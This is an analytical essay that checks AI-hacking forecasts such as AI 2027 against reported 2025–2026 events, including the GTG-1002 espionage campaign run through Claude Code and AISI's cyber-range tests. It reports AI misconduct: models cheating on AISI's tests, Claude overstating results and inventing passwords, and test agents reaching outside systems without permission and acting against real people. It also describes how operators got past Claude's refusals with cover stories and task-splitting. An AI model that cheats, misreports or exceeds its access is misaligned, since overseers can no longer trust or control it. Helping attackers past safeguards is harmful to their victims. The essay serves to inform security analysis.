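| Government Office for Science | AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity | By 2030 | Expert workshops and general AI trends |
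| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | AI scares lead to a US–China deal | Late 2020s | Estimates for chips, not for the scares |

Of these works and *AI 2027*, only Dean's supplement calculates a date for AI hacking. The others mostly agree that American labs are vulnerable to a determined state, but they could all be repeating the judgement of the same small group of security experts, since RAND's levels and Nevo's advice appear in several of them.

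These papers also mostly expect AI to become dangerous at hacking before it surpasses people in general. Aschenbrenner had discussed superhuman hacking as a result of superintelligence. By 2026 the Government Office for Science had described a world where AI beats people at only a minority of mental tasks, including hacking. The argument that hacking can be checked automatically supports an early date for finding flaws, but not for long, undetected intrusions. A program can tell whether an attack opened a locked file, but it's much harder to test whether an alert security team would have noticed.

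The works disagree less about attack and defence than they seem to, because they discuss different targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, where operators may leave software unpatched for years. For instance, an attacker could switch hacked thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing surges that could burn out transformers that take years to replace. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. The Centre for Future Generations likewise describes small companies suffering most while large ones cope. A town that can't afford to replace its old water controls could be in more danger even as the best-defended software gets safer.

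The works do conflict over heavily guarded data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could disable one fairly easily, a successful attack in the Centre's scenario delays the project by a month, and *Plan A* depends on such data centres containing AI as skilled as the best human hackers. Harris and Harris add that many data-centre components come from China, which could have tampered with them before installation. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is the best precedent for sabotage, and it only partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues. It shows that a state can get into a guarded site and damage equipment, but a deterrent would have to stop the project, and stop it again after each repair.

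## 2025: the reported AI-run espionage campaign and the forecasts for that year

*AI 2027* predicted few major cyber incidents for 2025. It forecast that the best American model would be useful for hacking by December, scoring 80 percent on Cybench, but that China would not steal a top American model until 2027. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude through accounts on its service to attack companies and government agencies.

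### The GTG-1002 campaign

The main source on the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. If a handful means four to six, the group got into 13 to 20 percent of its targets. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop, for instance, reported at the start of *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

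The attackers wrote a control program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software. An operator entered a target, and the program gave Claude one small technical job after another, kept the results and moved the attack on to its next stage. Several copies of Claude worked on different targets at the same time, mostly using free tools that professional security testers also use. Claude surveyed each target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. When an exploit worked, Claude collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy agency.

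Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into jobs that each looked harmless on its own. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing on December 17, 2025 that the group had also spread the jobs over many accounts and hidden where it was connecting from (transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

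Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The company then spent ten days banning accounts, warning the organisations affected and working with the authorities. The bans ended Claude's part in the campaign, but the spying may have continued, because the attackers had left backdoors in some victims' systems and Anthropic saw signs that they had passed their access to other teams.

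### Where people decided and what Claude got wrong

People chose the targets, and they had to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it and the use of stolen passwords to get further into it. They also decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each target counts as a campaign, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions, though presumably there were fewer because most of the attacks failed.

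The decisions were quick. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a victim's database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. An operator therefore couldn't assume that any password Claude reported was real. Testing them takes time and can alert defenders, who watch for failed logins. Anthropic thinks such errors are still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

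### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the company describes this figure in several ways. In the full report, it is the share of "tactical" work, with people contributing 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the summary, it is the share of the campaign, and in Graham's written testimony, it is the share of tasks. These shares could be quite different. In the two timed examples, people account for 1 to 14 percent of the hours, so the 10 to 20 percent probably includes other work, such as checking Claude's claims.

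None of the versions seems to include building the control program. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose the attacks would have taken people 800 hours and Claude did 85 percent of that work, or 680 hours' worth. If the control program took another 400 hours to build (an invented figure), Claude's share of the whole project falls to 57 percent. But the group can reuse the program, so Claude's share of a second campaign would return to 85 percent. The lower number is better for judging how much one attack depended on people, and the higher one is better for judging how many attacks the same people could run next year.

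The figure also divides the work between AI and people, with no share for ordinary software. According to Anthropic, the control program tracked the attack and determined when to move to the next stage, and conventional tools did much of the scanning. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in the days after the announcement that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done anyway.

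Anthropic based its estimate partly on speed. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have typed. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) That rate is good evidence that a program was sending the requests, but weaker evidence about who was making the decisions, because a simple script that asked Claude many narrow questions would produce the same rate.

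Klein's account was more modest than the headline. He estimated that the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI, and said Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic because it still needed an operator. But Anthropic's summary had described a large attack "executed without substantial human intervention". The phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", from the title of a November 26 press release by the House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), fits the evidence better.

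### The dispute over evidence

Security companies that report a campaign normally publish "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic published none. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, this left defenders unable to find out whether they had been victims too. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them.

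The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a blunter critic, an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who thought the report "smells like bullshit" because outsiders could verify so little of it. Djnn wanted to know which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and how a response team could recognise an AI agent on its network.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Sharing the indicators this way would help those companies spot the same group on their own services, but it would not help a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement unless Anthropic had already identified the manufacturer as a target and warned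 it.

Publishing the indicators would have settled less of the dispute than the critics implied. The indicators could have confirmed that the attacks took place, and perhaps helped other analysts check the link to China, but they couldn't have shown that Claude did 80 percent of the work. To check that, outsiders would need the prompts and Claude's replies, which Anthropic has. Easterly asked for this kind of material, including prompts, code samples and failures. It's a pity that Anthropic didn't publish a few edited exchanges, which wouldn't have helped other attackers much.

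Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Anthropic did have policies to promote, and at the hearing Graham asked for government testing of models and limits on selling advanced chips to China. But LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta had given away the weights of its own models. And by announcing the campaign, Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed for up to two weeks.

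Critics had a better reason for caution in Anthropic's record. According to The Stack, the company's head of security said in 2024 that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. A security researcher then pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the published example.

### Attribution to China

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six and took weekends off. According to Graham, they took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't reveal.

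Office hours are easy to fake, and they fit many other employers in the same time zone. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that the company was making accusations without evidence, though the ministry would presumably have said this regardless of the evidence.

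Several people wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model. "The Grugq", a well-known security researcher, asked why they needed one if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she would have expected them to build something in-house, where no American company could watch. She suspected they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message.

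Saade's theory doesn't fit well with the group's efforts to hide. People who want attention don't usually split their work over many accounts and disguise their connections. Graham had a simpler explanation, that Claude was especially good at coding and at working as an agent. Dean's forecast from April 2025 supports him. Dean expected that in December 2025 the best Chinese model would solve 50 percent of Cybench and have a hacking horizon of 12 minutes, compared with 80 percent and 50 minutes for the best American model. A Chinese hacker who believed those numbers would have a good reason to risk using the American model.

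### What later evidence adds

Little new information about GTG-1002 itself has come out since. The hearing added detail, but all of it came from Anthropic. Graham conceded there that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques, agreeing with part of Beaumont's complaint. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, has an entry titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* that describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry shows that specialists took Anthropic's report seriously, but it follows the report too closely to be independent confirmation.

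Anthropic's later work makes the general picture more believable. Its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This report did include indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Anthropic also connected its main spying case to a Russian group that Microsoft had investigated separately. By then the company was saying that people often did no more than oversee attacks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

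Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separated high-risk users from the rest. GTG-1002 fits that description well because it combined common tools with an elaborate control program.

It therefore seems very likely that a capable group used Claude for real intrusions in September 2025, and fairly likely that the group worked for China. The 80 to 90 percent figure is one company's estimate, and nobody outside the company has been able to check how it was calculated.

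### Other AI-assisted attacks of 2025

Klein described how attackers' use of AI progressed quickly over the year. In March, they were copying text from a chatbot to build malicious software or deceptive emails. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. In June, Anthropic identified an extortion campaign, which it made public in August as "vibe hacking". The intruder started from compromised remote-access connections and used Claude for the attacks, but people still directed the work throughout. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is right, the operator's job shrank within about three months from directing each step to approving a few of them.

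Other companies reported less dramatic uses of AI. On October 8 the security firm Volexity reported, with technical indicators, that a suspected Chinese group it tracks as UTA0388 was using language models. It inferred this from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, but warned, according to The Stack, that no single clue could prove it. Volexity did not have the prompts, so it could say much less than Anthropic about how the work was divided between the hackers and the AI. OpenAI reported the same month that attackers had used its models to develop, among other things, basic prototypes, of low to middling quality, of software for controlling infected computers.

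In November Google reported malware that queried language models. Ordinary malware contains its instructions, so security products can be designed to recognise them. Malware that gets instructions from a model after infecting a computer contains less that defenders can recognise in advance. It also depends on the model's owner continuing to provide access, unless the attacker runs the model privately.

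Tests outside the AI companies suggest that Anthropic's account was at least technically possible. Researchers at New York University built a similar framework with a publicly available version of ChatGPT, and it automated large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing, the investor and former Twitter security chief Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent and ten professional testers looked for flaws in a live network. The agent did better than nine of the ten, and 82 percent of the flaws it reported were real.

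### Against AI 2027's figures for December 2025

Dean's figures for the end of 2025 describe the best model inside a leading American company, released or not.

| Measure | Forecast for December 2025 | Closest real evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 80% | 82% in November 2025 | Number of attempts; unreleased models |
| Hacking horizon | 50 minutes for five top professionals | No direct measurement | – |
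| Top hackers replaced, 8-hour job | 1 | About ten people in GTG-1002, by Anthropic's estimate | An operator still made decisions; most attacks failed |

Irregular's figure of 82 percent is the best match. Dean's curve doesn't reach that score until late January 2026, about two months after a model actually did. Differences in how people run the test could easily shift the result by more than that.

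The spending limit probably isn't one of the important differences. Half of the Cybench problems took the fastest human team 51 minutes or less. Assuming a wage of $200 an hour, five professionals would cost $850 for 51 minutes, and Dean allows the AI the same budget. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens for running a stolen model, $850 buys 170 million tokens. Even at ten times that price, it would buy 17 million, far more than most solvers would need for a problem of middling difficulty.

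The ten attempts that Dean allows per problem matter much more. If a model solves a problem in one try out of five, that problem counts as 0.2 of a solved problem when the score is averaged over single attempts. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A model that averages 82 percent on single attempts would therefore score higher under Dean's rules, and the forecast would have been too cautious. If the model needed ten attempts to reach 82 percent, the forecast was almost exactly right. An unreleased model may also have been ahead of the public ones, so Dean is unlikely to have been far too optimistic about this test.

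The rate of improvement is harder to compare. Anthropic wrote in November that its evaluations showed cyber abilities "doubling in six months". If that referred to the length of task a model can complete, it would mean a fourfold rise in a year, slightly slower than the fivefold rise in the hacking horizon that Dean expected during 2025. If it referred to test scores, it would be faster than he forecast, since he expected the Cybench score to take the whole year to double from 40 to 80 percent.

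GTG-1002 is limited evidence about the horizon. Fifty minutes of work by five people is about four expert-hours, while a ten-person team does 80 in one day. But a 50-minute horizon means finishing half of such jobs without help, and the attackers failed against most of their targets and stepped in at every major stage. It is fairer to compare the horizon with the stretches of work between those interventions. Claude worked alone for one to six hours at a time, and in the surveying stage it was much faster than a human team, so some stretches may well have contained more than four expert-hours of work. However, nobody has published how often these stretches succeeded, and the targets could have been much easier or much harder than the average job Dean had in mind.

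The comparison with ten hackers is also loose. Dean's measure requires 95 percent success and counts only top professionals. Klein's ten people were the staff that the same campaign would have needed, and much of their work would have been routine.

The scenario explains AI hacking as a side effect of training models to code, and this explanation holds up better than any of these conversions. Anthropic lists coding, working through long tasks and using outside tools among the abilities that made the attack possible. The attackers turned a product for programmers into a hacking tool. In the scenario, a model of this kind reaches the public only in early 2026, a few months after GTG-1002 was already using one.

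### Access instead of theft

Graham told the committee that nobody had broken into Anthropic or compromised Claude's code. The attack therefore bypassed the defences that RAND's security levels measure. A company could reach the fifth level, where even China's best operation couldn't steal its weights, and still unknowingly rent the same model to Chinese spies. To stop them, it has to recognise misuse as it happens.

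That is difficult because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Representative Seth Magaziner suggested at the hearing that a request to find vulnerabilities should set off an immediate warning. But the same warning would go off for every company checking its own systems, and these are the customers Anthropic most wants to help. Anthropic can look for patterns across many requests, as it did in September, but an attacker can make those patterns harder to see by using enough accounts.

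With ordinary access, a model's owner supplies the computing power, a large advantage over theft that the scenarios mostly leave out. In AI 2027, DeepCent steals Agent-2 and still falls behind because it has too few chips. GTG-1002 ran Claude on computers available to Anthropic, so American limits on chip exports didn't hold the attackers back. They were also using a leading American company's model 17 months before China's theft in the story.

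Because Claude's owner controlled access to it, the attackers had to deceive the model, make each request look innocent and hide their location, and they still lost their accounts within weeks. A group with stolen weights could train away the refusals and run the model for years with nobody reading the prompts. Attackers could do the same with a good enough Chinese model. Coates warned the committee that if China reached the same level with imported chips, American companies would no longer be able to hinder attackers with safeguards.

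The campaign is only weak evidence about whether China will steal a model. Spies who can rent a good hacking assistant have less reason to steal it. But in *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 mainly to speed up its own AI research, and OpenBrain never sells access to it. A government whose hackers already used Claude every day would still have reason to steal a model like Agent-2.

AI 2027 predicted that a public model could hack, and in the scenario OpenBrain promises the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. In the reported campaign, the attackers got past the model's refusals with a cover story and patience. Graham expected more such attacks and told the committee that sophisticated groups were already preparing for the next model.

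## 2026: AI hacking ability against the forecasts for 2026 and 2027

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release generally. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first withholds a dangerous model in January 2027, when it finishes Agent-2. Over the rest of 2026, other models caught up with Mythos Preview and then outperformed it on harder tests. There is now a good deal of evidence to compare with the scenario's claims about hacking, though almost all of it comes from tests without active defenders.

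### Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and check its guesses. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then searched different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy threw out findings that were real but trivial.

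Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, and could write working attacks for them when a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so $20,000 is the fairer price. That would pay for 100 hours of a top professional's work at $200 an hour.

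Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no piece here". Ordinary frames have few pieces, but someone can build a frame with so many that a real piece gets that number, and the program then writes data where it shouldn't. Developers had tested FFmpeg for years by feeding it millions of random files, but neither those tests nor any human reviewer had caught the mistake. The flaw wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a useful attack.

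Mythos Preview had improved more at writing attacks than at finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had one by morning. It still failed sometimes, as when it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but couldn't build a working attack from it.

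RAND's experts had doubted that a top criminal group would have a steady supply of zero-days. A group with a model like this would have one. RAND assumes that such a group has $1 million to spend on an operation, which would pay for 50 searches at the price of the OpenBSD search.

Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some findings so that they could later prove they had them. They estimated that they had thousands of serious flaws, partly on the basis of 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. The contractors worked for Anthropic, but their reviews are much better support than the company offered for its 80 to 90 percent figure in November 2025,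 and anyone can examine the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws.

### Part Agent-1, part Agent-2

Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently, and *AI 2027* explains Agent-1's hacking ability in nearly the same way. If this explanation is right, other companies should have reached the same level soon afterwards without aiming for it. OpenAI did so within weeks with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that British government testers found the two models about equally capable and also saw hacking skill as a by-product of general progress.

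Anthropic handled Mythos Preview more like OpenBrain handles Agent-2. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before others had similar models. Unlike OpenBrain, which tells almost nobody what Agent-2 can do, Anthropic published a 244-page description of its model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published such a description for a model it wasn't selling. The officials in the story see Agent-2 as an advantage over China, while Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a chance to give defenders a lasting lead, which meant telling them about the model.

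The story also seems right that a model like Agent-2 could find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. When Anthropic announced its model, software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws it had found. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4 percent had been fixed after seven months. The list may lag behind the actual repairs, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

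Carlini and colleagues, like Dean, expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They cite fuzzers, which test programs with random input. People once feared these tools would help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Even if both forecasts are right, a volunteer maintainer may still have a hundred new reports to handle in 2026.

### The spring range tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers competition problems and a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network. Attacking the range takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

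Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level competition problems. No model could solve any of these problems before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure doesn't show how well it would handle the industrial equipment.

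GPT-5.5 followed on April 30, completing The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Today reports that it scored 71.4 percent on the hardest competition problems, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier published 73 percent for Mythos Preview, so the two figures for that model differ by more than the two models' scores in Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also took under 11 minutes to solve a problem that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 12 hours.

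In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had now finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones was an easy target because AISI had planted a route through it, nobody was defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. Many real networks fit that description, so the result was already a concern for their owners.

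### Open models, cheating and agents that went too far

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview couldn't stop other developers from releasing similar models for anyone to download. In July, AISI compared downloadable models with the best private ones and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, a downloadable model would match April's Mythos Preview some time between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because it had measured the gap before downloadable models had a chance to match the private models' most recent jumps in ability.

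Dean's figures have a similar gap, about six months. They give DeepCent a hacking horizon of 2 hours in December 2026, which OpenBrain would have passed around June if its horizon grew steadily over the year. Dean compared the companies' best internal models, while AISI compared released ones, so the match may be partly coincidence.

AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test shows some skill, but not necessarily the skill the testers wanted to measure. People have to read the records of successful runs before they can trust a score.

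OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached outside systems without permission in mid-2026. In a separate incident at AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In *AI 2027*, the safety team can't tell whether Agent-2 would try something like this. Real companies saw agents overstep before they had a model that anyone compared to Agent-2's later versions. AISI's incident is weaker evidence about how a model would behave in ordinary office work, though, because it happened during a routine hacking test in which the agents already had an attack to carry out.

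### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability against thresholds that it set in advance. The highest is "Critical", which a model reaches if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, important real systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI first wrote that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra would reach Critical, and later decided that it did. OODA Loop notes that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

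The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where a model has to find flaws that nobody has planted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had come out in July, so this was a large gain in a few months. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that what is difficult for people isn't a very good guide to what is difficult for AI. But neither model solved any Elite challenges. The next results, from AISI, could easily give the impression on their own that AI could hack every target.

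### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that it expected to stay difficult for some time. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. The models had to get administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI told them only that goal.

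AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both models succeeded in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that the models "blew through" the new tests (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
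|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

A model that succeeds twelve times out of twelve could still have a true success rate of only 78 percent, since at that rate it would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Dean's count of top-hacker-equivalents requires 95 percent reliability, and AISI would need about 59 straight successes to show that with 95 percent confidence. The result is still far above April's 3 in 10, and it was achieved on a much harder network.

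The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They formed theories about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its ranges before. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had used mostly standard tools, and one of the critics' better points was that existing products could detect them. That point wouldn't apply to an attacker who invents new techniques during the attack.

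### How much the conditions helped

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only to security professionals it has vetted, and it still monitors their use. The story has no close equivalent to this restricted access, because OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to everyone and doesn't release Agent-2 at all.

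A setup error also gave the models a better start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI therefore treats the test as starting from a network that an attacker has already partly entered. That's a realistic starting point, since the extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 also began with remote access to the victims' systems. But Zero Energy didn't test whether the models could have gained that initial access themselves.

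The lack of defenders is probably more important. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but nobody to read the warnings or respond. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to cut it off. A team that needed a full day to react would have missed that run but could have stopped a median run by GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, the newer model's speed helps an attacker more than the $261 it saves.

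Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in a simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old computers. These differences in the network could have made the test harder as well as easier, because many real intruders get in through users and old computers. AISI calls its result a floor because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser could have improved it.

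### Human hours and the five-hour horizon

Dean forecast a hacking horizon of five hours for a team of five, or 25 expert-hours, by December 2026. The Last Ones, at 20 hours, is the closest match among the ranges with a published human time. That is four hours for a team of five if they can split the work evenly. The newer Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May, so a model appears to have nearly reached Dean's figure seven months early.

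There are two reasons not to accept that. A horizon describes success across many different jobs, whereas AISI ran the same job ten times. The Last Ones also had a planted route, so a solution was guaranteed. Dean's fivefold discount for such problems would turn four hours into 48 minutes, almost exactly his forecast for December 2025. That discount is rough, so a reasonable range for May is about one to four hours.

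Zero Energy needs no such discount, because AISI didn't know whether there was a way in. But there is no measured human time for it either. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it. If a top team of five would need five hours, the models have matched Dean's figure on this one job, and if the team would need a 40-hour week, the models have passed his April 2027 figure of 24 hours. Paying a good team that hadn't worked on the range to attack it would narrow this down, and it's surprising that nobody has published such a trial.

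Cost is much easier to compare. Five professionals at $200 an hour each would use up GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 in ten minutes.

AISI measures the length of task that models finish with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both estimates predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which exceeded both trends.

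| Source | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 5.9-fold |
| Dean, forecast for 2026 | 6-fold |

Dean's rate is almost the same as the one AISI estimated in February. AISI didn't know whether the spring models had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump. AISI may also be underestimating progress, because it stops a model after 2.5 million tokens, while the median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

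### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government before publishing, and they didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They didn't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

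The Americans had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

This discovery is hard to place on Dean's scale, which relies on knowing how long people would take. Specialists had examined the internet's cryptography for years without finding these weaknesses, so there is no human time to compare it with, and the work looks more like mathematical research than breaking into a network. The discovery could also be worth more than any single intrusion, since the same algorithm may protect millions of systems. How much more depends on details that the companies have good reason to keep secret.

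The models were unreleased, which matters for every comparison with *AI 2027* because its figures describe the best model inside a company. Public tests of GPT-6.2 Astra set only a minimum for December 2026. The statement strongly suggests that the real level was higher, at least in this field.

### Did real attacks follow?

AI was a normal tool for attackers by 2026. In May, Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout called it "a standard part of the attacker toolkit", as quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In the operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, people often did little more than oversee the attacks, as in the 2025 campaign. But those attackers had much less to work with than AISI's testers, because they were using a commercial service with built-in refusals and monitoring for misuse.

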